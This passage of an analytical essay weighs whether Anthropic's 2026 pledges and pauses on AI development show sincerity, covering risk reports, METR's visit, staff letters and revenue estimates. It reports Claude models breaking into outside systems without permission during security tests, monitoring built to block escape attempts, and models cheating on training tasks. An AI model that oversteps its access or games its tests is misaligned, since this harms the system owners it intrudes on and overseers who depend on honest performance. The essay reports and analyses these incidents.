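In February, Anthropic promised that if it had a large lead, it would delay alone, at least until rivals caught up. Favaro and Clark did not mention this promise in June, although it is the closest Anthropic still comes to promising to pause alone.

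The June pledge is also less formal than a commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Changes to that policy need the board's approval, and Anthropic has to publish them. The company revised the policy on 8 July, five weeks after the June post, and listed five changes, none of which concerned the pledge. Adding the pledge would have taken almost no effort and made it harder to abandon quietly. In an April revision, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it would have had that freedom without the policy.

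Risk reports now serve much of the purpose that the threat of a pause used to serve. METR reviewed the first report in May and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research at an earlier stage. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a month later.

### What Anthropic did about its June promises

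In June, Anthropic also promised to hold talks, publish the results and do research on verification, none of which depended on a pause by its rivals. It gave no budget and no deadline beyond "the coming months", so one meeting and a short write-up would satisfy the wording.

Anthropic returned to the subject on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It wrote that it would "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to coordinated "pacing", the word people in the industry by then preferred to "slowing". It did not mention the promised conversations or any results from them. This omission is weak evidence that it had neglected them, because the post was mainly about security and rival companies often talk in private. Still, nearly three months after the June post, Anthropic was describing its contribution in the future tense.

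METR's stay inside Anthropic from August to October was the clearest practical step towards verification. Inspectors of a pause would need much the same access to staff, computing records and internal test results. But METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which is easier than proving that research has stopped. Anthropic also decided what METR could publish.

Outsiders could judge Anthropic's commitment to the promised research better from a published budget than from another statement of support. Spending $100 million a year on ways to inspect chips and training runs, for example, would take about 0.12 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in November.

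### What Anthropic paused in the summer

In late July and early August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that Claude models had entered outside computer systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic then paused several kinds of work:

- Outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models stopped until Anthropic had new safety practices in place for them.
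- The company's own tests of this kind stopped briefly.
- The riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models stopped for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

Staff used the time to build monitoring that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. Both kinds of tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Some of the riskier training was still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

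Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks after a similar incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* said that both companies were taking precautions but that "neither is stopping".

#### What the pauses cost

Anthropic did not say how much the pauses cost, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Its annual revenue run rate was $65 billion in August and growing by about 31 per cent a quarter. If a three-week pause had delayed all of that growth by three weeks, revenue would have been about 6 per cent lower, or roughly $1 billion over a quarter. The real figure was probably much smaller, because Anthropic paused only some of its training, kept selling its existing models and, being short of chips, could use the idle ones to serve customers.

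A company with no interest in a wider slowdown might also have paused training. Models that break into other people's systems expose their maker to lawsuits and frighten its customers, so Anthropic had ordinary business reasons to stop and fix the problem. It also announced the pause only after most of it was over. The delay may have been sensible during an investigation, but it gave rivals no chance to respond with their own pauses and outsiders no chance to check that the training had stopped.

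Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Gizmodo said that calls for a slowdown made the labs look like champions of safety without requiring much initiative. It singled out Anthropic's support for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". Each adjective gives the company another reason to reject a particular scheme. But Anthropic had also stopped some training before any such mechanism existed, so Gizmodo's criticism fits the company's statements better than its conduct that summer.

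#### The larger effort in the spring

Anthropic had given up more in April, two months before the post. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Some researchers switched from training models to protecting them. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

For about a month, the company also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In February, they had thrown away three days of training on Claude Mythos after seeing signs of such cheating.

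These sacrifices show that Anthropic will sometimes slow its own work for safety and security, even when its rivals don't. They also had commercial benefits, because better security protects Anthropic's secrets and customers don't want a model that has learned to cheat. The company's growth didn't visibly suffer. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while the effort was under way.

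### The staff letter

In its August post, Anthropic referred to a letter that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed. The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for government help in building a way to slow AI. Its signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours of publication.

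The companies gave up almost nothing by endorsing the letter. But it put senior people at several rival labs on record in favour of the same mechanism, which Anthropic could not do by itself. If this made a coordinated pause more likely, it also made a false pledge riskier, as in the example of the two labs. Anthropic would find it harder to abandon a scheme its chief executive had publicly requested.

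Accidents are enough to explain the summer's training pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work after their own models had broken into outside systems, and each restarted most of it once new monitoring was in place. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The pseudonymous commentator Roon called them a possible success story for the letter, and said that next time the labs should slow down "proactively" instead of waiting for an accident.

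### The November threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build. In version 3.0 of the policy, the threshold was twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024, but Anthropic later revised that definition in July.

Anthropic had listed in version 3.0 what it would do at this threshold:

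- pursue ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for signs of trouble
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by looking inside the model
- become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- report on all of this, and let at least one independent expert review the reports

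A pause is not on the list, and Anthropic's two promises to delay don't make up for its absence. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, but OpenAI's newest model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk. Anthropic has therefore promised no delay in a close race where even one rival is careless or secretive, which is the kind of race it says it is in.

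Under the 2025 policy, the consequences would have been more serious. Anthropic had required at least the fourth level of security, strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If its next models proved as capable as it expected, Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, stop, or invoke the exception for reckless rivals and publicly acknowledge the danger. Anthropic removed this rule less than nine months before it said it had met the new threshold.

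A week after the threshold statement, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) did not lower the price range for the company's share sale. The shares then sold for more than the top of that range, so the statement had no visible cost. Later in November, Anthropic postponed the release of its next model. That delays some revenue, but it does not require Anthropic to stop training later models.

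### Costly, cheap and unclear

An act's value as evidence of sincerity depends less on what the company gave up than on whether an insincere company would have done the same. METR's visit cost little money, but a company with something to hide would have had more to fear from it.

| Act | What Anthropic gave up | Why an insincere company might have done it too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving engineers and freezing features, April | Weeks or months of product work | To protect its secrets and improve its models | Costly, but before the pledge |
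| The conditional pledge, June | Nothing so far | It wins goodwill at little risk | Cheap |
| Promised talks and verification research, June | No stated budget | A small effort would satisfy the wording | Unclear |
| Endorsing the staff letter, July | Nothing directly | Its rivals endorsed it too | Cheap |
| Pausing riskier training, August | Several weeks of some training | To avoid lawsuits and reassure customers | Unclear |
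| Hosting METR, August to October | Control over an unflattering finding about its August risk report | It could redact the evidence | Costly |
| The threshold statement, November | Nothing visible | Securities law punishes misleading investors | Cheap |
| Postponing a model release, late November | Some revenue | To fix problems before customers found them | Unclear |

Marcus is right about the pledge itself. His argument is weaker if he means that Anthropic never makes sacrifices for caution, because the spring effort and METR's visit both required them. But neither required Anthropic to stop building more capable models, as a pause would.

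### The case for and against pausing alone

Anthropic could answer Marcus most directly by stopping without waiting for its rivals, but it argues against doing so. Some of its critics think it should stop, or at least change course, on its own.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Giving up a job is clearer evidence of sincerity than most companies offer. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged others to resign too. His advice conflicts with Anthropic's view that careful people do the most good by working at the frontier.

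Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, has stayed at the company. The Center for AI Safety reported that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk. Someone who holds both views could favour a pause later while seeing little need for one now. Recognising the right moment is difficult, especially since Anthropic says its own thresholds have proved ambiguous.

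#### The price

Suppose Anthropic had stopped developing new models for three months from June, and its run rate had stayed at $47 billion instead of growing by 25 per cent, as in the earlier example of a freeze. At the closing run rate, its revenue for the quarter would have been $11.8 billion instead of $14.7 billion, or about $3 billion less. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion, so it could have afforded the loss of revenue.

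The larger danger is that customers would leave and not return. If the lost growth never came back, revenue would be a fifth lower in every later quarter, while payments for chips would stay the same. The short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines a worse outcome, in which a pause by Anthropic alone wipes more than $800 billion off the value of other AI-related companies within two days. The numbers are fictional, but the title fits the theory of costly signals, which holds that people would take the alarm seriously because of what it cost.

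#### What a lone pause might achieve

Supporters hope that a short, public pause, open to inspection, would pressure OpenAI and Google to follow and would persuade governments that the danger is real. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos from the public in April got officials' attention in a way that essays had not. A distant rival would also have little time to catch up in three months.

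If one lab paused alone, its rivals' reactions would also help show whether the labs are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because those reactions would be harder to fake than statements.

Anthropic argued, however, that a pause by one company would only change which company was in the lead. That could have happened quickly, since Anthropic's lead in June was narrow. In February, the company had also argued that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research.

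Whether Anthropic's lead matters depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, any leading lab will probably manage it, because no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic will fail too. The lead helps only if alignment is hard enough that a careless developer would fail but a careful one would succeed. Many researchers think this middle case is likely, but Anthropic would also have to be the careful developer, which Coxon doubts.

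Anthropic paused the riskier parts of one stage of training for several weeks over the summer, and Claude Opus 5 still led Artificial Analysis' index in August. This is only slight evidence of how a pause affects a lab's position, because OpenAI had paused as well and Anthropic's pause covered much less than its whole research programme.

If no other company joined a pause, a fixed end date would limit the damage. Anthropic could announce a three-month pause, invite inspectors, and resume on schedule. But it probably couldn't do this twice. If rivals used the first pause to get ahead, they would have little reason to take a second one seriously, and Anthropic would have less of a lead to give up in exchange for their pausing too. Someone who expects the danger to be much greater in a year could reasonably want Anthropic to wait until then. The same reasoning would let Anthropic put off a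 pause every year, unless it said in advance what would make it pause.
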